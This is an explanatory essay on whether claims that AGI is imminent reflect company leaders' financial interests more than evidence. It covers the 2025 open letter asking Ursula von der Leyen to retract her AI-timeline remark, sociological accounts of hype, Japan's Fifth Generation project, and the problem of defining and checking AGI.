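# Claims that AGI is near, and the case that they reflect financial interest more than evidence

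## The argument and the letter that put it to the European Commission

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A timeline claim is a prediction of when either will arrive. Researchers disagree about the exact definition of AGI, and this affects the dates because AI will meet a less demanding definition sooner. The Oxford report *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, for instance, requires only that AI match humans at "most economically useful cognitive work", and on that definition finds it plausible that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier.

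The chief executives and founders of companies that build AI or sell the chips for it often give shorter timelines of a few years or less. A group of scholars argues that these claims serve the companies' finances, that nobody has given them rigorous support, and that governments that repeat them base policy on speculation at the public's expense. In November 2025, some of these scholars put the argument to the European Commission, the EU's executive, in response to a single remark by its president, Ursula von der Leyen.

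### From "some expect" to "we expect"

Von der Leyen had made a more careful version of the remark in February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she noted that three new generations of models had appeared in little more than a year, then added, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." She did not say who expected this or base any argument on it. Most of the speech was about investment and how European industry could adopt AI.

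On 20 May 2025 von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

The date had barely moved, since a year from February 2025 and "next year" in May 2025 both point to 2026. But the expectation now belonged to "we" instead of "some", and a listener would naturally take "we" to mean the Commission, or at least the EU institutions that plan the budget. Von der Leyen had also added a baseline of 2050, which made the expected date seem to have moved about 24 years earlier since the budget talks of 2019 and 2020. She gave no source for either date.

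Von der Leyen made the remark while arguing for a more flexible EU budget. She said that 90% of the current budget is committed in advance and less than 4% is flexible, which she thought far too little when nobody knows what will happen next. Her first example of something unforeseeable was AI, followed by natural disasters. She concluded that nobody can say today how far innovation will have gone by the end of the next budget period.

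Von der Leyen offered a confident prediction about the next year as a reason to distrust predictions, which is slightly strange. She may only have wanted to illustrate how far expectations can shift within one budget cycle, in which case the exact date didn't matter. The case for a flexible budget doesn't depend on the AI example, since she also cited the pandemic, floods in Italy and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in the same speech. Still, as head of the Commission, she had told a room of budget specialists that AI was expected to approach human reasoning in 2026, and it was reasonable to ask what she based that on.

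### How the Commission's sources came out

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, filed a freedom of information request for the basis of the remark. A 2001 EU regulation lets the public request documents from the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU. The Commission promises a reply within 15 working days of registration in its standard acknowledgement, which Le Borgne received after a different request (*I would like access to guideline*). The scientists who later relied on ICCL's request complained of "a lengthy process", so it seems to have taken much longer. Such a delay would not be unusual. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, told The Brussels Times (*European Ombudsman at a crossroads*) that 70% of her inquiries into access requests at the Commission concern delay.

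Combs reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission eventually handed over the sources and quotations behind the remark. They came from three company leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose firms build AI models, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose firm sells the chips that these models run on.

This was a valuable find for critics of AGI claims. People often allege that industry talk shapes what politicians believe, but a politician's own institution rarely documents the connection. However, the find connects company leaders only to a remark in a speech, not to a law or a spending decision. Combs also names the three men without quoting their forecasts, so a reader of that account can't tell whether von der Leyen repeated them faithfully or made them stronger. If one of the men had said "a few years", for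 example, the Commission would be partly at fault.

### The letter of 10 November 2025

ICCL published the scientists' open letter on Monday 10 November 2025. MLex counted 73 signatories from Europe, the UK and North America in *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later there were more than 200, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025). Kris Shrishak, a technologist and senior fellow at ICCL, signed the letter, and Abeba Birhane leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. The signatories' fields included computer science, cognitive science, psychology, ethics and sociology, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims*. Two signatories sat on the UN's high-level advisory body on AI, according to a news report quoted in saubeidl's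 *Scientists Challenge von der Leyen's AI Timeline Claims in Open Letter*.

The Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* reproduces the opening of the letter. The signatories called von der Leyen's statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and the remarks behind it "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", made without empirical evidence or formal proof. They wrote that the three men's claims about superintelligence and AGI are "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives and not rigorous science". The signatories thought von der Leyen was damaging Europe's credibility as a source of scientific knowledge by repeating such claims without independent verification, and that she was doing so during a speculative bubble that AI hype was helping to inflate.

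The Commission's particular duties made this worse in the signatories' eyes. It both regulates AI and buys it, so, on CADE's summary, they wanted its staff to be able to assess what the industry tells them impartially. They asked von der Leyen to do three things:

- retract the statement;
- evaluate the marketing claims of AI products diligently;
- seek impartial scientific evidence in future.

In its announcement, *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission*, ICCL also complained that the president was promoting hype "that serves these companies" instead of dealing with the discrimination, privacy violations, and psychological and environmental harms that citizens already face from AI. Shrishak warned that the Commission risked "proposing harmful policies, wasting public funds and being complicit in AI harms".

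Of the two opening charges, "unscientific" is easier to defend than "inaccurate". If the Commission had nothing beyond the remarks of three executives, it had no scientific basis for its own forecast. But in November 2025 nobody could yet know how a forecast about 2026 would turn out, so the signatories could show at most that the available evidence did not support it. Their mention of formal proof is also odd, because no forecast about a technology comes with one, including a sceptic's forecast that human-level AI is decades away.

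Another difficulty is that the phrase "profit-motive and ideology" combines two different explanations. A chief executive who talks up AGI to raise money might stop once the money no longer depended on it, while a sincere believer would keep saying the same things even with nothing to sell. The signatories may well be right that both motives are present, but the two call for different responses from someone deciding how much to trust the claim.

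Some of the coverage overstated von der Leyen's remark. Her phrase was "approach human reasoning", and the signatories stayed close to it with "nearing human reasoning". MLex reported her as saying that AI would *reach* human-level reasoning. So did Walsh (2025), in *Politicians like experts, AI has visionaries, and that's a problem*, which also misdated the May speech to November. Combs described the remark as a statement about superintelligence, a word she did not use in the budget speech.

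### What the Commission answered

A spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ quotes the spokesperson in *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*: "We are saying that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested." The spokesperson argued that governments should keep their plans flexible and not tie them to predictions that are five or ten years old. Responsible planning, in the spokesperson's view, means "preparing for different scenarios" and does not require guessing the future.

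The spokesperson's defence is a fair account of what the budget speech was for, but a much less convincing account of what von der Leyen said. "We expect this to happen already next year" gives one outcome and one date. Someone preparing for different scenarios would describe several and give some idea of how likely each is. The Paris wording, "some expect", would have fitted the defence far better because it presents the expectation as one view among others.

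The reply, as RTÉ reports it, also doesn't address the question of sources. The Commission could have cited work that compares older forecasts with what happened, to test whether AI has advanced faster than they suggested. It could also have made a stronger version of its own argument, like the one in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, which calls the uncertainty about dates substantial and says Europe should prepare anyway. A government can plan for an event it considers merely possible without announcing that it expects the event next year.

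Von der Leyen's later language has been closer to the spokesperson's version. At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, she told leaders and technology executives, including Amodei, that the EU and the US "need to be strong partners in AI" (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI*). Around the same time, she wrote that AI was developing exponentially and was the most important technology of our time, with risks for free, democratic societies (ICTbusiness, *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*). These are large claims, but they don't include a date for human-level reasoning.

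Von der Leyen has continued to face questions about whose advice she takes. *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Euronews, 2026) reported that 41 members of the European Parliament had questioned her choice of the Siemens chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, as an adviser on industrial AI. Four civil society groups also took the appointment to the European Ombudsman.

### The ChatGPT link

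ICCL made a separate complaint to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's own use of AI. RTÉ reported in *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* that the Commission's response to an access-to-documents request had included at least one link that came from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Shrishak argued that a public body should disclose any use of generative AI in a public document and name the tool, even if staff have checked the output.

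The link is fairly weak evidence. It suggests that an official used ChatGPT at some stage, perhaps only to find a web page, but doesn't show whether ChatGPT wrote any of the response. A Commission spokesperson told RTÉ, "We have our own GPT tool," adding that "there is always human oversight" and that the Commission had updated its staff guidelines in May. This answer was also weak, because an in-house tool doesn't explain a link from OpenAI's product. Human oversight doesn't meet ICCL's request for disclosure either, which matters to readers outside the Commission whether or not someone inside has checked the text.

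The Ombudsman had raised similar concerns before. In the *Closing Note on the Strategic Initiative*, which covers how the Commission decides on and uses AI, the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to reflect further on how to keep its use of AI transparent. The same inquiry led to a proposal that staff who oversee AI systems be trained to verify what the systems produce, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *European Ombudsman makes suggestions to help ensure accountability*.

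No outcome of ICCL's complaint appears to be public as of early December 2026. In the spring, the current Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, described three ongoing AI inquiries in The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, and none of them was about ICCL's complaint. They covered AI standards, a code of practice under the EU's AI Act, and outside experts' use of AI to assess bids for EU funding. Anjinho has since acted on the last of these, in *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use* (2026), but that inquiry came from a different complaint.

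### The argument in five premises

The signatories wrote a short public letter, and Shrishak and Birhane a short opinion article, so neither text sets the argument out step by step. Put together with the wider criticism of AGI claims, it comes to roughly this:

1. Claims that AGI is near are too vague to check.
2. Where people can check them, the evidence does not support them.
3. Those who make the claims gain financially from them.
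4. That gain, more than evidence, explains the claims, so listeners should discount them.
5. Governments act on the claims, and the public pays.

Von der Leyen's remark is a good example of vagueness, because "approach human reasoning" doesn't specify a task, score or threshold. The year she gave is now almost over, and a supporter and a critic could each still maintain that events had proved them right. But vagueness makes a claim as hard to refute as to confirm, so a critic can't call the same sentence both uncheckable and inaccurate. To hold both of the first two premises, the critic has to apply the charge of weak evidence only to claims definite enough to test.

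The heads of Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI stand to gain if investors and governments expect AGI soon. Von der Leyen has no comparable stake, so the profit motive explains at most why the three men made the claim, not why she repeated it. Poor checking is one possible reason she did. That same autumn, the EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, made a claim about AI and patents that probably rested on a retracted preprint by a doctoral student, as Science|Business reported in *Research commissioner appears to cite discredited study in AI speech*.

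The argument depends mostly on the step from saying that people gain from a claim to discounting the claim. Walsh, who broadly sides with the signatories, offers a weaker version of this step. In Walsh's view, what industry figures tell politicians may or may not be true, but it is always partial, and they intend it to bring themselves the greatest advantage. If so, a government should look for other evidence before relying on them, though they may still be right. The weaker version is enough to support the signatories' request that the Commission seek impartial evidence. Their request for a retraction doesn't really need a claim about motives, since a forecast without adequate support is a bad basis for an official statement whoever first made it.

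For their policy argument, Shrishak and Birhane cite the Commission's AI Continent plan as well as the budget speech. The plan refers to an expected leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also list public costs, from software contracts to the electricity that data centres consume. The speech alone would be weak support, because von der Leyen used the forecast to ask for a more flexible budget, not for any particular spending on AI. To show that the public pays for claims about AGI, a critic needs a decision that would have been different if nobody in government had believed those claims.

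## What counts as hype

The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen said that AI hype was helping to inflate a speculative bubble, and ICCL accused her of promoting that hype. Much of the wider case against AGI claims depends on the word "hype", which people also use for anything they are tired of hearing about. A workable definition of hype is a claim that is stronger than its evidence and spread in a way that draws attention, money or support. An engineer who privately overrates AI isn't hyping it, and neither is a company that loudly advertises something its product can demonstrably do.

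### Error, optimism, advertising and fraud

Hype is easy to confuse with honest error because both can end in a failed prediction. Suppose an engineer studies ten years of steady improvement in batteries and predicts, with a margin of error, that it will continue for another five. If progress then stops, the prediction was wrong, but it wasn't hype, because it was no stronger than the evidence at the time.

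A researcher can be sincerely optimistic about AGI with or without hyping it. One who says "I hope to see AGI in my lifetime, but I can't show that I will" isn't exaggerating. The same researcher would be hyping AGI if they presented that hope to investors as a finding.

Nobody who reads "the best coffee in the world" on a café window expects a study to back it up. American courts call such exaggeration puffery and don't usually treat it as a promise. Company leaders would have a weaker case for calling their AGI dates puffery, because they give those dates in essays and interviews, where people expect a considered view. The Commission took remarks by three of these leaders seriously enough to cite them as sources.

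Exaggeration is fraud only if, roughly, the speaker states something false, knows that it is false or doesn't care, and means others to rely on it. A founder who fakes a product demonstration to raise money has probably committed fraud. A founder who predicts that next year's model will match human experts usually hasn't, even if the model falls far short, because a prosecutor would have to show that the founder didn't believe the forecast. It is therefore legally safer to exaggerate how soon AI will reach a milestone than what it can do now.

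The definition can be hard to apply because it requires judging how strong the evidence is, and people inside AI companies see models and test results before anyone else does. A claim that looks baseless to outsiders might be reasonable for someone who has seen those results, so outsiders can say only that the speaker hasn't supported it publicly.

### Whether hype must be false or deliberate

A forecast can be hype even if it comes true. A founder could have told investors in 2012 that within about ten years anyone would be able to chat with a computer and have it write a passable essay. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the forecast would have come true almost exactly on time. But if the founder had no prototype, no relevant research and no particular reason for choosing ten years, it was still hype, and anyone who acted on it would have been lucky.

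Whether AGI arrives next year or in another 50 years, the date alone won't show whether company leaders had good grounds in 2025 for predicting it. But a speaker who makes many bold forecasts and keeps getting them right probably knows something, even if they can't explain it well, so their next forecast deserves more weight. A single correct forecast is much weaker evidence that they do.

A claim can be hype even if the founder making it believes every word. A sincere founder isn't lying and generally isn't committing fraud, but sincerity adds no evidence for the claim. An industry can also produce a lot of hype without anyone planning it. If investors prefer confident founders, the most confident ones get the money, and the industry fills up with people who sincerely overstate what they can do.

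Some scholars include intent in their definition of hype. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes hype as something that people mobilise "deliberately and strategically" for economic, cultural and political ends. This may well be true of many cases, but a critic who makes intent part of the definition has to prove it every time, usually from public statements that either a cynic or a believer could have made.

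Others define hype much more broadly. Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies*, argue that hype is more than exaggeration or distortion. They call it a "structuring condition" tied to funding, legitimacy and power, which affects what futures people consider possible and worth paying for. This definition is useful for studying a whole industry, but if hype needn't involve exaggeration, calling a claim hype doesn't imply that it lacks evidence. Critics can't call AGI claims hype in this broad sense because they attract money, and then dismiss them as exaggerated.

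### How a promise becomes an obligation

The broader view of hype draws heavily on the sociology of expectations, which studies how predictions affect the people who make and hear them. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes the field's approach as a shift from "looking into the future to looking at the future". A sociologist taking this approach would ask who says AGI will arrive by 2030, to whom, and what the listeners do about it, rather than whether the prediction is right.

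Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of innovation, worked out much of the basic account in the early 1990s. With later additions, it goes roughly like this:

1. A researcher or company promises that a new technology will do something valuable.
2. The promise gives other people a reason to join in, so funders, partners and recruits arrive.
3. The funders turn the general promise into specific requirements, such as a working prototype within three years. What was an option for the researchers is now an obligation.
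4. Rivals can't safely ignore the promise, because they will have fallen behind if it turns out to be right. They start their own programmes and make matching promises, which makes the first promise look more credible.
5. Results come in, and the people who made the promise strengthen, qualify or drop it. The cycle then starts again.

Geels and Smit, quoted in Pollock and Williams's *The business of expectations* (2010), argue that overoptimistic forecasters set their first promises high to attract sponsors, get a topic onto the agenda and build "protected spaces" for the work. They deny that these forecasters are simply ignorant or short-sighted. A protected space might be a laboratory with five years of guaranteed funding, where researchers can work before they have much to show.

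The obligation in the third step is supposed to keep promises under control. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) argues that people who make promises can be "held to future account", in a passage quoted by Pollock and Williams. According to Brown and Michael, failed expectations in medical biotechnology have sometimes severely damaged the credibility of whole professions and industries.

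But Pollock and Williams doubt that this discipline works equally well for every promise. A long-term prediction may be so distant and depend on so many technical uncertainties that nobody ever has to answer for it. A shorter-term one can face scrutiny and perhaps some penalty. So a company leader risks more by predicting AGI for next year than for sometime this century.

Believing a prediction can also help make it true. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the complexity of chips would keep growing exponentially. The industry believed him and kept funding the research needed to make components smaller, so the prediction held for decades. An AGI forecast could work in a similar way. If it brings in billions of dollars for chips and researchers, AI will probably advance faster than it otherwise would have, giving some support to a forecast that began with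 little.

This effect has limits. Pollock and Williams object to the idea that any vision could come true if enough trusted people repeated it, because it ignores the content of the prediction and the work behind it. Moore's prediction succeeded partly because the laws of physics allowed much smaller components, and confidence could not have sustained it otherwise.

The sociologists' account also gives company leaders a fairly good defence. A new technology can't show results until someone has paid for the work, so somebody has to ask for money based on a promise. The economist Albert Hirschman made the related argument in 1967 that people often start large, worthwhile development projects only because they underestimate the difficulties, and then find solutions once they are committed.

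I think the defence justifies making promises, but not overstating them.

A founder can tell venture capitalists that a project will probably fail but will be enormous if it works. Venture capitalists expect many of their investments to lose money, so they are well placed to take that bet. A government that plans around the same promise needs better grounds, because taxpayers haven't chosen to take that risk.

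### Deep hype, myth and conspiracy theory

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI doesn't fit the usual pattern of hype, in which excitement about a product rises quickly and then collapses into disappointment, and introduces the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future. Almost nobody can verify such promises now, so excitement and investment can continue for much longer.

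On this account, nine kinds of uncertainty sustain deep hype. Four are about the technology: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five are about its consequences for governance, the economy, geopolitics, human survival and ethics. Vagueness on each point lets listeners imagine the version of AGI that suits them. An investor might think of profits and a general of military advantage.

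Belsunces Gonçalves calls the stories that fill these gaps "sociotechnical fictions", meaning imagined things presented with the authority of science, so that audiences don't recognise them as fiction. They suit venture capital because it backs companies that have no profits yet but some chance of enormous growth. According to the paper, venture capinvestors explicitly encourage founders to overpromise.

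Belsunces Gonçalves thinks that AGI's promoters present it as near enough that investors must hurry, but distant enough that nobody has to answer for a missed date. The examples don't quite show this, because they come from different people who disagree, and several of their dates are close enough to check. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In 2024 Altman wrote of superintelligence in "a few thousand days", and Amodei said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, pointed to about 2030. The paper also states that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles, but it doesn't compare the dates of the forecasts with the dates of funding rounds, which would be the obvious test.

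The paper is also inconsistent about whether AGI is feasible. It begins by calling this controversial, but later describes AGI as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". Nobody has shown that AGI is infeasible, so the later claim is itself stronger than its evidence.

The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the AI industry, makes a more political argument about what it calls the mythology around AGI, which it describes as "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. Its best example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate harm from data centres, arguing that people won't coordinate to solve climate change anyway and that AGI has the best chance of solving it. The institute points out that people who sold earlier technical fixes at least had to show how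 they would work. AGI is promised as a solution without any mechanism, even though the harm from pursuing it is definite.

Schmidt's argument shows how a belief in AGI can be used to justify almost any sacrifice. It doesn't show that the belief is false, although the word "myth" suggests that the belief is both false and a convenient excuse. The institute also argues that people who warn that AGI could destroy humanity promote the same exaggerated picture of it. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this kind of criticism "criti-hype".

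The AI Now Institute exaggerates as well. It writes that AI firms "constantly assert that AGI is months or weeks away", citing a January 2025 essay by Altman and a 2023 Microsoft paper. In the essay, Altman expressed confidence that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and in the paper, Microsoft researchers claimed to see "sparks" of it in GPT-4. Both claims are bold, but neither is a prediction that AGI will arrive within weeks.

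In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, published in MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2025) traces the problem to the myth of a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything. Heaven calls such a machine "a dream, unmoored from reality" rather than a technology, and writes that once readers see this, other parallels with conspiracy thinking become obvious.

Heaven's comparison of AGI to a conspiracy theory has some merit. People who believe in a conspiracy theory can usually explain away a failed prediction, and someone who expects AGI can always move the date. But the parallels stand out only to a reader who already accepts that AGI is a dream, so they can't be the reason for accepting it. Engineers also move the dates of bridges and aircraft that they eventually finish. And people who expect AGI can point to AI systems that keep improving, whereas a typical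 conspiracy theorist has no comparable progress to show. Belsunces Gonçalves partly concedes this, noting that AGI draws credibility from the visible progress of generative AI.

All three critiques risk turning "hype" into a label for whatever the critic doubts. One safeguard is to ask the critic for the exact claim, the evidence the speaker had at the time, and the weaker claim that evidence would have supported. If the critic can't suggest a weaker claim, they are probably using "hype" only to express disbelief.

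### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American answer

An older case is easier to judge because its deadlines passed long ago. At a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, Japanese researchers and officials presented plans for a "fifth generation" of computers. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the ten-year project in 1982. Its planners hoped for machines that would converse in ordinary language, translate, interpret images and draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge. They chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They aimed to build hardware that could make up to a billion such inferences per second.

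The planners did have some evidence. Researchers had built expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to narrow problems such as diagnosing blood infections, and some of these worked well. This was a reason to expect more and better expert systems, but not machines that could hold a conversation, because nobody had shown that hand-written rules could cover the range of things people talk about.

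Rivals' responses largely fit van Lente's account. Britain started the Alvey programme in 1983, with a budget of about £350 million, and the European Community followed with its own, ESPRIT. In the United States, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book in 1983 warning that Japan could take the lead in computing. Feigenbaum had co-founded companies that sold expert systems, so the warning also served his business interests.

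That same year DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme to build a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. The AI Now Institute attributes the programme to the promise of new military capabilities, anxiety about Japan and the hope of opportunities for private companies.

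By 1992, Japan had spent more than 50 billion yen on its project, or roughly $400 million at the time. The researchers built working parallel computers and the software to run them, but not machines that could hold a conversation. Meanwhile, ordinary commercial computers had become so fast and cheap that few companies wanted specialised ones. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

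The American programme cost about $1 billion over a decade. DARPA's test vehicle could follow a road near Denver at low speed, but it was far from ready for battlefield use, and the agency ended the project in the late 1980s. Around the same time, a new head of DARPA's computing office sharply cut AI funding, so the disappointment also hurt researchers who had promised much less.

The AI Now Institute calls the programme "universally acknowledged as a failure". The programme largely failed to keep its promises, but that description is too harsh for everything the money paid for, because DARPA also supported work at Carnegie Mellon University on speech recognition and self-driving vehicles that later researchers built on. The institute's comparison with the present is also loose. It writes that progress then, as now, depended on scaling up computing power and data, but the programmes of the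 1980s relied heavily on hand-written rules, while today's models learn from enormous amounts of text.

Computers can now converse, translate and interpret images, so much of what the Japanese planners promised has come true, though decades late and by a different method. A sceptic who concluded in 1992 that computers would never do these things would also have been wrong. The project's failure was evidence against its method and schedule, but only weak evidence about what computers could eventually do.

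The Japanese case also complicates the idea that money explains inflated claims about AI. The ministry's officials had no shares to sell or venture capitalists to please. They may have wanted budgets and prestige, and the participating companies had commercial interests. But a public body still made promises well beyond its evidence, and other governments spent heavily in response. A critic who blames today's AGI claims on financial interest therefore has to show that the claims would be more modest without it.

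## Whether a claim that AGI is near can be checked

People can check a forecast if they agree beforehand on what would settle it. For "AGI by 2030", they would need to agree on what counts as AGI and who decides whether it has arrived. The critics' first premise is that claims about AGI don't specify either, which is true of some of the most prominent claims but not all of them.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Huang announced that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society, a group of AGI researchers with its own conference and journal, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither had given a definition, a test or a threshold.

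The term AGI has had more than one meaning almost from the start. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can do nearly any job that would otherwise need human intelligence. Legg coined it again in 2001, unaware of Gubrud's paper, for a book that emphasised the ability to learn to solve new problems. A system with a vast number of fixed skills might meet Gubrud's definition but not the book's.

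### What each definition would count as proof

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Amodei dislikes the term AGI, so *Machines of Loving Grace* describes "powerful AI" instead. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a remote worker does on a computer, with more skill than the most capable humans, and could work alone for days or weeks and control laboratory equipment. Millions of copies could work separately or together, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

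In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. A person could approve some steps, open the bank account and sign contracts, but the AI would do the rest. Suleyman considers passing this test a milestone on the way to AGI and calls a system that could do it "artificial capable intelligence".

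The Decoder reports in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* that Legg places AGI on a scale. "Minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole human range, including producing new scientific theories and symphonies.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters, uses a much more detailed definition, given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AGI must be commercially available and outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

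| Definition | What would count as proof | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | AI outperforms people at more than half of valuable work | Which people, whether physical work counts, and whether "most" means tasks, hours or wages |
| Amodei's powerful AI | Nobel-level results in most fields, plus the other abilities and the millions of fast copies | Which fields are relevant, and who judges work such as novels |
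| Suleyman's test | $1 million in the account after a few months | Whether that means sales or profit, and how many attempts the AI gets |
| Legg's minimal AGI, as reported by The Decoder | AI handles ordinary mental tasks about as well as a typical person | Which tasks, and how many failures would disqualify it |
| LEAP's AGI, from the Forecasting Research Institute | More than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists | How panelists would measure performance in every occupation |

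These definitions measure different things, so the same system can pass one and fail another. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition that measures task performance. It failed under definitions that use human psychological tests or the ability to learn new skills efficiently. The paper reached no verdict under economic definitions, because they would have required evidence of AI replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored all the definitions alone, so another researcher might score some of them differently.

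Another problem with OpenAI's definition is that work changes as machines take it over. Most people farmed in 1800, and a combine harvester now does much of that work far better than they could. Nobody would call the harvester AGI, partly because people now do other jobs. LEAP avoids this problem by comparing AI with how professionals performed in 2025.

Suleyman's test leaves less to argue about, but an AI could pass it through luck. Almost every human would fail it, so failing doesn't show that an AI is below human level. In 2023 Suleyman wrote that something like this "could be as little as two years away". *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Suleyman was still describing it as the next big milestone. Because Suleyman wrote "as little as", the prediction wasn't strictly wrong, but the test was definite enough for anyone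 to see that no AI had passed it by the earliest date.

Anthropic made Amodei's claim firmer when repeating it to the US government. Amodei had mentioned 2026 only as a possibility, but in March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected such systems "in late 2026 or early 2027". The change resembles the one from "some expect" to "we expect" in von der Leyen's speeches. Anthropic's definition was also easier to meet, because it listed four properties instead of six. It left out the millions of copies and the requirement that the AI use a computer better than the most capable humans. Amodei returned to the full definition in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

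Even so, Anthropic gave the White House a deadline and a list of requirements, which makes its claim far easier to check than Huang's.

### The case against the term

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that researchers should give up AGI as the field's overall goal. They describe six "traps", which are problems that already affect AI research and that talk of AGI makes worse:

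1. Illusion of consensus. People use the same word and assume they share a goal. Journalists, for instance, repeat claims about AGI without noticing that researchers mean different things by it.
2. Supercharging bad science. Vague concepts make it easy to inflate results. One research team took a model's ability to link objects with a wider visual scene as evidence of "imagination".
3. Presuming value-neutrality. Researchers treat a choice about what matters as purely technical. Proposals to define "universal intelligence" do this when they ignore the social goals behind the definition.
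4. Goal lottery. Incentives or luck decide what the field pursues. Researchers chase top scores on popular benchmarks for money and prestige, even where the scores are a poor guide to how a model works in practice.
5. Generality debt. Developers promise a system that can do everything and put off deciding what it is for. If they advertise it as able to act in any environment, nobody can test it under standard operating conditions.
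6. Normalized exclusion. Researchers leave out people whose knowledge they need. Claims that AI will replace the experts in some field often reach the news without any comment from those experts.

Most of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' argument concerns how researchers should choose their goals, and a goal can be bad even if everyone can check claims about it. The problems most relevant to forecasts are the illusion of consensus, bad science and generality debt. They recommend highly specific language, which would suit forecasts well. For example, a company leader could predict that by 2028 an AI will prepare 90% of an accounting firm's tax returns without needing correction, instead of predicting AGI by then.

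But a set of narrow predictions could fail to show whether AI will soon be able to do most kinds of mental work at once, which is what governments most want to know. A general term such as AGI is useful for asking that, as long as its users define it.

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender write in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that definitions of AGI vary "in ways that primarily suit the economic arrangements" of those trying to build it, or the mystique of fringe ideologies. They cite OpenAI's charter, a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profit, and a statement by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition".

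The profit figure is their best example, because nobody trying to measure intelligence would choose it. Zuckerberg's answer is evidence of vagueness but not of convenience. The charge is also hard to test, since almost any definition could suit a company. An easy one lets it announce success early, while a demanding one like Amodei's lets it promise investors larger returns. The charge also doesn't explain LEAP's definition, which comes from a research institute with no AI model to sell.

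Aguilera Briones argues more modestly that a definition from someone who profits from a particular verdict is less suitable as a public standard, though not necessarily false. People would similarly distrust a safety standard written by the company it regulates.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, rejects the concept of AGI. The subtitle of Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls AGI an "illusion" that distorts and distracts digital governance. In a 2024 work that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote, Mueller called it "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes".

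If "AGI" had no meaning, a law that took effect when AGI arrived would be unenforceable. The sceptics' claim that AGI is decades away would also be as meaningless as the claim that it is two years away. Mueller's objection doesn't work against LEAP's definition, which is meaningful but difficult to measure. It is much stronger against people like Huang, who use the word without defining it.

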